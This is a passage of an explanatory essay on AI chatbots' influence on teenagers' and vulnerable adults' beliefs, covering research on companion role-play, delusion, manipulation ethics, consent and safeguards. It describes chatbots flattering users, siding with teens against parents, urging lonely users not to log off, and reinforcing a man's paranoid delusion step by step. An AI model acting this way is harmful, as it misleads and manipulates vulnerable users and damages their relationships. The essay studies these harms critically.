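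Nobody in this experiment talked to a chatbot, and Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. The parents were choosing for their children, so their answers don't show that adults are less drawn to warmth themselves. Trust and closeness could make a teenager more willing to accept what a chatbot tells her, but that still needs testing.

### What teenagers say about chatbots

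Teenagers who use companion chatbots for months sometimes describe larger effects. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts apparently written by people aged 13 to 17.

Some of the posts concern role-play, in which the user and the chatbot act out a story as characters. One user noticed that the characters they often played were affecting their behavior and how they saw their own personality. Another was becoming more like their characters than they were comfortable with. Namvarpour and colleagues call this identity bleed. A third user sometimes couldn't tell whether something they remembered had happened in a chat or in real life.

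Other users welcomed the changes. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, found it less awkward than trying them with a person, and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then felt confident enough to tell a crush how they felt. Erikson would probably have called both exploration.

In role-play the user writes half the dialogue, so identity bleed may come as much from self-persuasion as from anything the chatbot writes. A boy who plays a ruthless prince every evening sees himself acting ruthlessly, and if Bem's theory of self-perception is right, he might conclude that he is ruthless. Amateur actors and players of tabletop games describe something similar. Unlike a theatre group or a gaming group, a chatbot is available every evening for as long as the user wants.

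The posts can't show how common any of this is, because people post when something has troubled or delighted them, and the researchers' keyword search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or trouble in everyday life. Software guessed the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of teachers and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 5% of those it labelled as teenagers' were not, and it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts. The posts also can't establish whether role-play changes teenagers, since a teenager who is already becoming more confident may choose to play confident characters.

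Pupils in Shanghai gave quite different accounts. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, surveyed 152 pupils, aged 16 on average, and interviewed 15 experienced users aged 16 to 19. Several found chatbots "excessively compliant". One said that "conflict is a crucial part of emotional experience" and that unconditional agreement gives only brief comfort. Another would not take a real emotional problem to a chatbot, and a nineteen-year-old who had confided in one found its replies formulaic.

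If many teenagers see through flattery like this, a flattering chatbot influences them less than adults fear. But only a few of the 15 made these points, and they said that teachers and parents in the city where they went to school encouraged AI for studying and hardly discussed it for anything else. People may also handle a serious problem late at night differently from how they say they would.

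The same pupils trusted chatbots a lot with schoolwork. One said that if she had chosen option B and the chatbot answered D, she would "definitely believe it". So a pupil who would never confide in a chatbot might still accept its claims about the death penalty while writing an essay.

In the survey, pupils who rated themselves as more resilient trusted AI slightly more, and among pupils older than about sixteen and a half, the socially anxious trusted it less. These results don't support the idea that fragile teenagers trust AI most, but the links were weak, and most pupils probably had homework in mind when they answered.

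### Distressed adults

Distress doesn't reliably make people easier to persuade. People have to take in a message before it can persuade them, and someone who is preoccupied or exhausted may take in less of it. In a 1992 review, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood found that people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than people with high or low self-esteem. In 1990, Bless, Bohner and colleagues found that sad students were persuaded more by strong arguments than by weak ones, while happy students were persuaded about equally by both.

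In the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice from AI, people with the most severe problems followed the advice somewhat less often than others, though most of them still followed it.

A depressed person may also be hard to move from a harmful belief. William Swann and colleagues reported in 1992 that depressed people were more inclined than others to seek out unfavourable opinions of themselves. If a woman tells a chatbot that she is a burden to her family, a reply about how hard it must be to feel that way could sound to her like agreement. Her score on a belief questionnaire might not change, because she already believed it, but her daughter would find it harder to persuade her otherwise.

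Distress seems to affect how much people use AI. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, review a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. So distressed teenagers may be influenced more because they have more conversations, even if each conversation affects them no more than it would anyone else.

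### How a conversation can build a delusion

People prone to delusions are a separate case. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it and that the people around them don't share. Delusions are a main symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality.

Suppose a man who has barely slept for a week notices a grey car outside his flat on three nights. He asks a chatbot whether someone could be watching him. It replies that his unease is understandable and suggests keeping a record. The next night he pastes in a list of dates and times and asks what the pattern is. Because he has asked for a pattern, the chatbot looks for one. It points out that the car tends to arrive soon after he does, and compliments his attention to detail.

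He now writes that his employer must have sent the car. The chatbot generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. That conversation already treats the car as suspicious, so asking why his employer would do this fits better than questioning the idea. The chatbot repeats his own guess to him in calm, well-organised prose. If the product stores memories, tomorrow's conversation may start from that guess. When his sister says the car belongs to a new neighbour, he trusts her less than the chatbot because she hasn't seen the record.

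Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is watching him, and he assumes a chatbot is twice as likely to support his suspicion if he is right as if he is wrong. Each supportive reply then doubles his odds, so five replies raise them from 1:9 to 32:9, which makes him about 78% sure. But if the chatbot would have supported him either way, he is wrong to count its replies as evidence, and he should still be at 10%.

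The review by Nagata and colleagues describes four roles AI might play in psychosis. AI can set off symptoms in someone who had none, amplify early ones, help develop a delusion as a "co-author", or become the subject of the delusion, as when a person believes the chatbot is in love with him. In the example, the chatbot amplifies the man's suspicion and then helps him write the story about his employer.

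### What the cases establish about cause

In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. They had her chat logs, which recorded what the chatbot wrote and when, including a message telling her she wasn't crazy. But the woman had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescription stimulant, and either can contribute to psychosis. Her doctors could not find out what would have happened without the chatbot.

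Some people would develop psychosis after heavy chatbot use by coincidence. A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues, which covered studies from many countries, found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year. Among 100 million chatbot users, that would be about 27,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. Psychosis often begins in the late teens and twenties, when chatbot use is common. Early symptoms can also lead to heavy use, since someone awake at four in the morning with racing thoughts has few people to talk to.

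Nagata and colleagues also describe a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. For example, if 20% of the others were intensive users, more than a third of the high-risk group would be. The high-risk group were also more likely to have had conversations with AI that involved paranoid or grandiose ideas they already held. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it can't show whether the conversations strengthened those ideas.

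The reviewers conclude that AI may shape or amplify psychotic experiences "rather than being a direct cause". The evidence supports their caution but doesn't rule out a direct cause, because the studies that could detect one haven't been done. A chatbot could also make a delusion worse without causing the illness. If the man's suspicion would have faded after two good nights' sleep, a chatbot that turned it into a theory about his employer has seriously harmed him.

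### The missing experiment on minors

A search found no randomised studies that measured whether AI changes minors' beliefs, though it covered only one archive of research papers. The closest results concern other outcomes. Kim and colleagues measured trust and liking. Nagata and colleagues describe research in which adolescents took more risks after an on-screen character encouraged them and fewer after one discouraged them, which at least shows that a virtual adviser can change what adolescents do.

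Ethics is a large part of the reason there are few experiments on children. To test whether a slanted chatbot could turn a girl against her friend, an experimenter would have to try it, and debriefing doesn't reliably undo a belief. Under American rules for federally funded research, scientists can generally expose children to more than minimal risk only if the child might benefit, or if the extra risk is minor and the study concerns the child's own condition. Parents usually have to give permission too, which tends to exclude teenagers who hide their chats from their parents.

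Researchers could avoid most of this by repeating Knoll's museum study with AI as a third source of ratings. Visitors of all ages would judge how risky something was, see a rating from adults, teenagers or a chatbot, and judge again. Briefly changing their mind about the danger of crossing on a red light wouldn't harm anyone. If the researchers asked again a month later, they could compare how long the shift lasted at each age.

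Researchers could also measure susceptibility with true information. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In one version, people learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. A school could use the same approach to correct common misconceptions about sleep or nutrition, and compare pupils' responses with their parents'. A teenager who readily accepts a correction might still resist a falsehood, so this would measure only part of what parents worry about.

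Researchers could also randomise who gets a protection. If some teenagers who already confide in a chatbot got the version that asks about the other person's side, nobody would receive anything worse than they already had. Warnings could be randomised too, following *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), in which some participants saw a general warning about AI before a chatbot tried to persuade them. With minors, the chatbot could argue about something harmless, such as whether school should start an hour later.

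Some companies restrict what under-18s can do with their chatbots, so a user just under 18 may have a different product from one who has just turned 18. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so researchers could compare them as a natural experiment, with the users' consent. But many teenagers give a false age, and the result would apply only to people of about 18.

Comparing effects between age groups takes far more participants than measuring a single effect. If a chatbot shifted adults' opinions by 0.2 standard deviations and teenagers' by 0.3, researchers would need about 12,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or perhaps half that if they also measured everyone's opinions beforehand. They could start with the British study of political persuasion, which had tens of thousands of adult participants, enough to check whether people aged 18 to 24 changed their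 views more than older people did and whether those changes lasted longer.

No ethics committee should approve a trial in which a chatbot encourages delusions in people prone to them. Researchers can instead have software simulate a patient whose suspicions grow over fifty messages, and record when each chatbot questions those suspicions and when it adds new ones. This would show how chatbots respond, but not how real patients would react. To study patients' reactions, clinicians could offer those who already use chatbots a version that asks about sleep, suggests ordinary explanations and encourages them to talk to someone they trust. They could randomly decide who gets it first, and check on everyone each week.

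## When influence on a forming mind is wrong

If a year-long trial showed that a chatbot had permanently lowered a girl's opinion of her parents by half a point, they still wouldn't know whether it had wronged her. A novel or a history teacher may have changed her outlook more, and few people would object. To judge whether influence is wrong, philosophers ask whether it was manipulative, whether she agreed to it, whether she is glad of it later, and whether the people behind it owed her more than a stranger would.

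### Hidden influence and induced mistakes

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. A manipulator affects a person's decision in a way the person doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice, typically by exploiting a weakness such as a bias, a fear or a low mood. On their account, influence counts as manipulation only if someone intends to hide it, and manipulation is more worrying when it targets one person's particular weaknesses.

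In one of their examples, a man who worries about his weight plans to spend the evening drinking. His friends know this and post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides not to drink. The articles are true, and he already thought he shouldn't drink, but he would feel manipulated if he found out why his friends had posted them. If they had asked him to stay sober, he could have weighed their request along with his other reasons. The best argument for this account is that it explains why people can feel wronged by influence that did them good.

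Some manipulation is obvious to its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that people who give in to pressure they can see have either been coerced or acted on a bad reason, and that neither is manipulation. Their view implies that a companion chatbot isn't being manipulative when it openly begs a lonely thirteen-year-old not to log off, though most parents would say it is.

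The philosopher Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), describes three levers a manipulator can pull: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from the setting the manipulator himself considers ideal.

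One of Noggle's examples resembles the girl's quarrel. Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul, and some disappointment is appropriate. Paul dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her. This is manipulation even if Paul never lies, because he is trying to produce an emotion that he himself thinks is out of place.

Noggle can also explain why a con artist is manipulating people when a therapist using the same technique is not. A therapist who tries to bring a patient's feelings closer to the facts is counselling her, even if he never gives her an argument. This helps in judging support chats, where much of the influence may come through feelings.

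Sincere influence is the hardest case for Noggle. A racist who stirs up fears he shares isn't manipulating anyone under this definition, just as someone who believes the earth is flat isn't lying when he says so. Noggle accepts this, and adds that sincere racism may be worse than manipulation. But a language model may have no view about how angry a girl should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's 2025 version defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty belief or emotion, or a choice against one's better judgment. We could then compare the girl's anger with the facts instead of looking for the chatbot's beliefs. We would still have to judge how much anger the facts justify, and Noggle wrote in 1996 that reasonable people often disagree about such things.

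Undecided people are another difficulty. The writing assistant didn't lead the boy away from an opinion on the death penalty, because he had none, and most of what it suggested was true. If he made a mistake, it was in what he paid attention to. He had begun to think about a murder victim's mother, and he forgot her as the suggestions came in. Noggle's ideal of relevance covers this, because true statements can draw attention away from other things that matter. For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, it would depend on whether somebody had meant the suggestions to influence him without his noticing.

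### Influence with a warning on the screen

In the co-writing experiments, opinions shifted just as far when researchers told people that the assistant was biased. If manipulation has to be hidden, a company might still hope to avoid it by putting up a warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in support chats with 2,610 adults. Each person discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label, some saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, and others saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". For a fourth group, the warning also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

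The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But they didn't clearly make people less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to make peace. People who saw the warnings felt just as understood and cared for as people who saw no label.

The results don't rule out a small benefit. The longest warning could have reduced people's certainty by as much as 0.20 standard deviations, about a third of the gap Cheng's team had earlier found between users of endorsing and disapproving chatbots. Everyone in the new experiment used the flattering chatbot, so the experiment measured the effect of the warnings, not the effect of the flattery.

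Defenders of the hidden-influence account can say that the banner warned users that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong, but didn't identify the replies in which it did. A user who read the banner still had to work out whether she was wrong this time, which is what she came to ask. This defence would fail if people still believed flattering replies when each one was labelled as flattery, and they well might. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found in 2010 that people who dismissed a shop's flattery as insincere still had a more favourable gut reaction to the shop.

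Noggle noted in 1996 that a person can know someone is playing on her emotions and still be manipulated, so on his view a label doesn't settle the matter. This fits the experiment better, because reading a banner doesn't help a user who keeps a mistaken view of her quarrel. A warning does affect blame, since a company that posts one is more honest than one that doesn't. But if the company knows the warning doesn't work and keeps the flattery because users like it, it can't fairly claim that they chose to be misled.

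### What a request for comfort covers

People can often make influence acceptable by agreeing to it. A patient who starts therapy agrees to have her beliefs questioned, and without that agreement the same questions might be an intrusion. According to *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, ethicists typically require five things for informed consent: the person must be capable of deciding, receive the relevant information, understand it, choose voluntarily and agree.

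A teenager's ability to make decisions depends partly on the circumstances. In 1982, Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell found that 14-year-olds reasoned about hypothetical medical treatments roughly as well as adults did, while 9-year-olds did less well. In the Gillick case of 1985, Britain's highest court ruled that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she fully understands what it involves. But Laurence Steinberg and colleagues argued in 2009 that teenagers who reason like adults when calm still have less self-control when they are upset or with friends. A fifteen-year-old may therefore be able to agree to use a support app when she is calm, but be in a poor position to decide whether it should change her view of her father when she is upset. A distressed adult can be in a similar position, though the law still presumes that she can decide for herself.

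Someone who is fully capable of consenting may still not have agreed to the change that results. Psychiatrists face an extreme version of this problem when they test psychedelic drugs as treatments for depression and addiction, because the drugs sometimes change what patients care about. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes a study of long-term smokers in which those who quit often looked back on quitting as one of the least important effects of the treatment. In an early analysis of studies of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said for the worse.

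These patients came for relief, and would have considered the treatment a success if their symptoms had gone and their values hadn't changed. The girl similarly wants to feel better. She might well agree to let the chatbot question a harsh thought she has about herself, but she would probably be puzzled if someone asked whether it could also lower her opinion of her parents.

Two ethicists, Smith and Sisti, proposed telling patients before psychedelic therapy that they may become more outgoing or more open to new ideas. They anticipated the objection that informed consent might still be impossible, since people can't imagine such a change until it happens. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry* adds that the changes are also hard to predict. A girl using a support chat can more easily imagine becoming a little more suspicious of people. But there is no obvious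 moment to ask for her consent, because the change may build up over a hundred evenings, none of which seems important enough to need a consent form.

Human therapists raise a milder version of the problem, because patients may drift towards their therapist's values, and someone who sought help with insomnia hasn't really agreed to that.

People don't consent to most of the influences that form them. Children don't choose their first language, their parents' religion or the books in the house. If influence without consent were always wrong, every upbringing would be wrong. It seems more reasonable to require consent when whoever is exerting the influence could easily have asked for it or stands to gain from the change. A campaign group that slants a homework app, for example, could have told the pupils. A teenager's consent wouldn't always be enough, because Feinberg's right to an open future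 also protects choices she will only be able to make as an adult.

### Being glad of it later

Parents often count on later approval instead. A boy who hates piano practice may be grateful for it at thirty. In a 1972 essay on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin argued that parents may overrule a child when they can appeal to what the child will come to welcome. This idea is attractive because the person most affected still gets to judge the decision, even if only afterwards.

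A person's later approval may not justify an influence, because the influence can produce that approval. The philosopher L. A. Paul imagines an offer to become a vampire. Even if every vampire is glad to be one, a human learns little from that, because becoming a vampire also changed their tastes.

Suppose sixteen-year-old twins with strict parents confide in different chatbots for a year. One twin comes to believe, through her chatbot's persuasion, that their parents are controlling, and she is glad to have realized it. The other chatbot persuades her sister that their parents are doing their best, and she is glad it talked her out of a sulk. Since both girls approve, we can't tell from their approval which chatbot treated its user well. If they had swapped chatbots at the start, each might have approved of the opposite change.

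Regret is better evidence, because it appears in spite of the influence. Some users later told Claude that a message it had drafted for them "wasn't me". But regret can also come from other people's influence. If the first twin regrets her anger a year later, it may be because her parents have spent that year telling her she should.

People's approval also depends on when and how someone asks them. Most writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues objected to AI making them seem more extreme, yet approved paragraphs that did. When the team used scoring models to reduce distortions that writers had objected to, writers became less willing to accept the AI's text. A company could cite either the writers' stated wishes or their choices as proof that it was giving them what they wanted.

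Some philosophers try to break the circle by asking how a person came to hold a view. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it, as long as nothing impaired her ability to reflect on that process. In his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, he asked whether she would feel alienated from the view if she reflected on its history. Applying this test to the first twin would mean showing her that her chatbot took the user's side against parents in almost every conversation, whatever the parents had done. If her anger then felt foreign to her, it wouldn't be fully her own, but it might be if she could still explain why she was angry.

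Researchers have come close to running this test. In one of the co-writing experiments, some people were told right after writing that the assistant had been biased, but they kept their new opinions. They may have thought those opinions over and made them their own, or the arguments the assistant left out may still not have occurred to them. Christman requires reflection that the influence hasn't distorted, which is hard to tell without an independent standard of good reflection.

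Alfred Mele pays more attention to the process. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes Ann, a hard-working philosopher who developed her values over many years, and Beth, whose dean has her brainwashed overnight into holding and endorsing the same values. Mele argues that Beth isn't autonomous with respect to those values, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control what she values, and she practically can't get rid of them. Her endorsement doesn't change this, so his account isn't circular.

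Beth, however, already had settled values for the brainwashers to override, while a fifteen-year-old is still forming hers. A year of chats is also much slower than a night of brainwashing and involves her own thinking throughout. Stefaan Cuypers and Ishtiyaque Haji have suggested that adults may instil values in a child as long as she can still grow into someone who is responsible for her own choices. This avoids relying on her later approval, but other people then have to decide which abilities she will need.

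### What a confidant owes

A shop assistant can praise how a coat looks on a customer to sell it, but a therapist who praised a patient's anger to keep her coming back would betray her, even if he used the same tone and much the same words. The relationship seems to make the difference, which is the best argument for including duties of trust. Noggle suggests that friends have an unspoken agreement not to manipulate each other. Patricia Greenspan has argued that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and that these terms vary.

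A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must by law put another person's interests first because that person depends on their judgment. In 2016, Jack Balkin proposed that online companies should owe similar duties to the people whose personal information they hold. Support chats fit this idea well, since users reveal their weaknesses, rely on the advice and can seldom check it.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit from whatever harms users. Therapists who charge by the hour also have a conflict of interest, because they earn more from patients who never get better, but unlike chatbots they hold licences that can be taken away.

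It is also unclear what would create these duties. It makes more sense to look at what the company encourages than at the user's trust or the company's promises alone. When a product remembers a girl's quarrel, asks about it the next evening and tells her it is always there for her, its maker has invited her to rely on it, whereas a spellchecker's maker hasn't, even if she types the same story into it. If trust were enough, a user could give a search engine's owner a therapist's obligations by typing her secrets into the search box, and if a promise were required, a company could escape the duties by writing "for entertainment only" in its terms.

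Even an invited confidant doesn't owe everything a therapist does. A good friend needn't know how to treat depression or keep clinical notes, but she shouldn't exploit what she hears, flatter someone into a bad decision or keep quiet when that person is in danger. Holding a chatbot to all of a therapist's legal duties could also backfire. A company worried about lawsuits might answer every sad message with a helpline number, and a girl who wanted to talk about a quarrel would have nobody to talk to.

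### Four cases

The table applies these tests to two support chatbots and two essay tools used by teenagers. It assumes that the tools change their users' views, although most of the experiments that found such changes were on adults.

| Case | Manipulation | Consent | Later endorsement | Duty of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A support chatbot challenges "I am worthless" | No, if it disagrees openly and gives true reasons. Yes, if it knowingly invents achievements to cheer her up. | Probably covered, because she came for relief and this belief is part of what hurts. | Likely, and worth something, because people who know her can check the chatbot's reasons. | Kept, as long as it also helps her reach a person if she is in danger. |
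| A support chatbot always sides with a teenager against her parents | Hidden influence: only if someone meant to conceal the bias. Noggle (2025): yes, if it makes her angrier than the facts justify. | Not covered. She asked for comfort, and nobody mentioned a lower opinion of her parents. | Likely, but worth little, because the chats helped to produce it. | Broken, because a loyal confidant would tell her when she might be wrong. |
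| An essay tool is secretly set to favour one policy | Hidden influence: yes. Noggle (1996): yes, unless whoever set it sincerely thought the missing arguments were irrelevant. | Not covered. He agreed to help with his writing and didn't know about the setting. | Possible, but he may change his mind when he learns about the setting. | Broken, especially if his school told him to use the tool. |
| An essay tool has an unintended slant | Hidden influence: no, because nobody hid it on purpose. Noggle (2025): perhaps, if it leaves him with a lopsided picture. | Partly covered. He wanted suggestions, but nobody told him which way they leaned. | Possible, but the slant may have helped to produce it. | Not broken at first. Broken once the maker knows about the slant and stays silent. |

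All four tests allow the chatbot to challenge the girl's belief that she is worthless, even though it is trying to change how she sees herself. But if it told her she was the most gifted person it had ever talked to, it would be replacing one false belief with another.

The secretly slanted essay tool does badly on almost every test. Whoever slanted it can't defend it as no worse than other assistants just because none is perfectly neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a man on a crowded train who is bound to bump into people. That doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

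Researchers have given people secretly slanted tools too. Jakesch and colleagues judged the harm to their participants minimal, no greater than that of ordinary advertising. They still invited participants afterwards to read an explanation of the experiment and a nonpartisan overview of the arguments about social media. A campaign group would have little reason to send pupils a similar explanation or overview.

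The tests give more conflicting results for the chatbot that always takes the teenager's side. Suppose her parents really do treat her cruelly. Then her anger is not a mistake, so under Noggle's 2025 definition the chatbot hasn't manipulated her. But she takes its agreement as an opinion about her family, when it would have told her the same thing if her parents had been kind. The chatbot has therefore failed her, even though it happens to be right.

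### When nobody intended the effect

The boy with the unintentionally slanted tool could write the same essay as a boy with a secretly slanted one, and end up with the same opinion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would say that only the second boy was manipulated. They argue that people expect accidents to shape their decisions, but don't expect somebody to meddle with them. Yet neither boy knew about the slant, and neither had a better chance of resisting it.

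Other philosophers think that manipulation does not require a plan to mislead. Marcia Baron argues that people manipulate if they aim to get what they want from someone and are reckless about how they get it. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method reveals good reasons to the other person. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to bring users back, and the training leads it to agree with teenagers about their parents because this keeps them returning. Nobody at the company wanted to damage any family, but they took little care to avoid it. This would be manipulation by Klenk's definition. Some philosophers would say that the chatbot manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence merely resembles manipulation.

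Someone can be responsible for an AI's influence whatever we call it. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict what they will do. A company can test for tendencies, so unpredictability is a poor excuse for them, though it is a fair excuse for a single strange reply.

Röttger and colleagues measured some of these tendencies from outside. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT nearly always changed readers' impressions of the writers in the same direction, so the cause is probably something the models share rather than one company's choice. Adding a short instruction to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the models' tendency to make writers seem more extreme. A company therefore can't assume it has dealt with a slant just by telling the model not to have one.

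How much a company is to blame depends on what it knew and when. A company that couldn't have known about a slant should fix it and tell users, but it hasn't done much wrong. A company that finds the slant in its own tests and keeps it because users like the product that way has chosen it, and becomes harder to distinguish from the campaign group. A company that doesn't test because it doesn't want to find out isn't much less to blame.

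A school that requires pupils to use an essay tool shares the responsibility, and it should ask the tool's maker for test results. The boy also has some responsibility, since he pressed tab before reading to the end of the suggestion. But he is a pupil using a tool that adults gave him, and he can't see the arguments it left out.

### Disagreements that evidence can't remove

Experiments could settle much of this, such as whether flattering replies persuade people even when each one is labeled, or whether teenagers who learn how a chatbot treated them disown the views they formed with it. But some disagreements would remain even if researchers had every chat and every company email.

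Suppose a homework tool secretly steers pupils towards believing that vaccines are safe, using only accurate and relevant statements. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would call this manipulation, because somebody interfered with the pupils' decisions without their knowledge. Noggle would disagree, because nobody is leading the pupils into a mistake. Measuring the pupils' beliefs wouldn't settle the dispute, since both sides can agree that the beliefs are true and that the tool produced them.

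Evidence can't settle how angry a daughter should be with a father who reads her messages. One family will consider reading them a serious violation of her privacy, and another will consider it an ordinary precaution. Until someone decides which view is more reasonable, nobody can say whether a chatbot that made her angrier led her into a mistake.

The twins' case raises a similar problem for later endorsement. At thirty, one might be glad she broke with her parents and the other glad she didn't, and both might be thoughtful, well informed and happy. A survey of thousands of such women could show which choice more often turned out well, but not whose approval should have guided a chatbot when the twins were sixteen.

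People would also still disagree about how much a company owes the girl who confides in its chatbot. Someone who sees the chatbot as an interactive novel may ask only that its maker be honest about what it is, while someone who sees it as a confidant may expect the maker to give up revenue rather than flatter her. A legislature could write either standard into law, but it would have to defend its choice on moral grounds.

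## Which safeguards work

Legislators have begun to write such standards into law, and companies and schools have their own safeguards. Most of these measures are meant to address suicide, sexual content, or children mistaking software for a person. Even if they prevent those harms, they may not stop a polite reply from lowering a girl's opinion of her friend, or a true statement from making a boy forget the other side of an argument.

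### Warnings about what a chatbot can't do

Warnings about bias or flattery did little to protect people in the co-writing and support-chat experiments, though a short lesson about AI helped people resist a chatbot that argued about politics. Another kind of warning tells users what the chatbot can't do. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 768 college students, whose average age was about 21. The students imagined that their university had introduced a chatbot for stress, sleep and study pressure. Half of them, chosen at random, read that it was no substitute for diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that they should contact a professional if their distress became severe.

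On five-point scales, students who read the warning scored about half a point lower on the risk of relying on the chatbot too much, and about half a point higher on willingness to seek professional help. Both effects are fairly large, at around 0.7 standard deviations. But nobody talked to a chatbot, and the study didn't measure opinions. The questions also closely followed the warning, so a student who had just read that she should contact a professional could see which answer the researchers hoped for when asked if she would.

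This kind of warning may still be more likely to work than a warning about bias, because it includes a step the user can take. For example, a girl who is told to call a number if she feels unsafe can call it.

Zhang and colleagues also told a random half of the students that the chatbot would protect their data, which raised their willingness to use it by almost half a point. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to promise data protection whether or not they provide it.

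### Less human-like or less flattering

Companies can also redesign the chatbot. In 2025, company staff, child-safety groups and academics met for two days to discuss how AI should treat 13- to 18-year-olds. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) reports that they agreed it should never play a romantic partner, imply that it is sentient, claim that only it understands a teenager, discourage them from leaving, or agree so readily that they stop reflecting. Participants disagreed about how much empathy it should express and whether general-purpose chatbots should follow the same rules as products made for teenagers. Their conclusions are expert opinion, and Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that they don't establish long-term effects.

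At the workshop, participants wrote two replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous when she talks to other friends. Both replies advised her to talk to the friend when they were both calm and explain how the jealousy felt. The plainer one also suggested talking to a trusted adult. The more human-like one claimed "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age" and asked her to report back what the friend said so they could plan her next message together. Participants considered the human-like reply riskier.

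In both replies, though, the chatbot accepts the teenager's account without asking why she thinks her friend is jealous. A chatbot can therefore avoid sounding human and still take the user's side. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a machine-like tone didn't significantly weaken the effect of an endorsing reply. Making chatbots less human-like probably does more to prevent attachment than to weaken that effect. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which adults grew more attached to an AI when it behaved more like a companion.

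There is better evidence that making chatbots agree less protects opinions. Adults were more certain they were right after talking to a chatbot that endorsed them than after talking to one that disapproved. But few people would use a chatbot that always disapproved. The more practical design, a chatbot that comforts the girl and then asks what her friend might say, has only been proposed.

The main proposal for writing tools is to hold back suggestions until the writer has drafted an idea. Nobody has shown that this protects opinions, but a 2024 study of maths tutoring is encouraging. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave tutors based on GPT-4 to nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students with an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in an exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed that loss.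 Pupils seem to learn more when they have to try first, but this may not apply to opinions, since forming one isn't much like solving an equation.

Balanced suggestions, such as one argument for the death penalty and one against, are also largely untested. They would stop the assistant from consistently pushing the boy in one direction, but he would still be judging its ideas instead of coming up with his own, and both suggestions might leave out the murder victim's mother. An assistant that first asked what had made him think of the subject would be more likely to keep her in the essay.

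### Keeping children out and letting parents in

Character.AI took a simpler approach in November 2025, when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. This keeps teenagers from picking up opinions from its chatbots, but only if the company can tell which users are teenagers, and it helps only if they don't move to another chatbot. Some of the users it cut off may have spent more time with friends, and others may have switched to ChatGPT.

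Many children give a false age online. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in 2022 that about a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had an account that listed them as 18 or older. OpenAI therefore began in January 2026 to estimate ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as the times of day they are active. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can prove their age with a selfie.

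Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and an age-prediction system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would miss 10 teenagers and put 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the teenage version, so a third of that version's users would be adults. A company could catch more teenagers by flagging people on weaker evidence, but more adults would then have to provide a selfie or an identity document. These error rates are invented, but any system that guesses ages involves the same trade-off.

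Formal age checks have problems too. When Britain began to require them for pornography and some other content in July 2025, downloads rose sharply for VPN apps, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Some people fooled face scans with a video game character. That October, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age.

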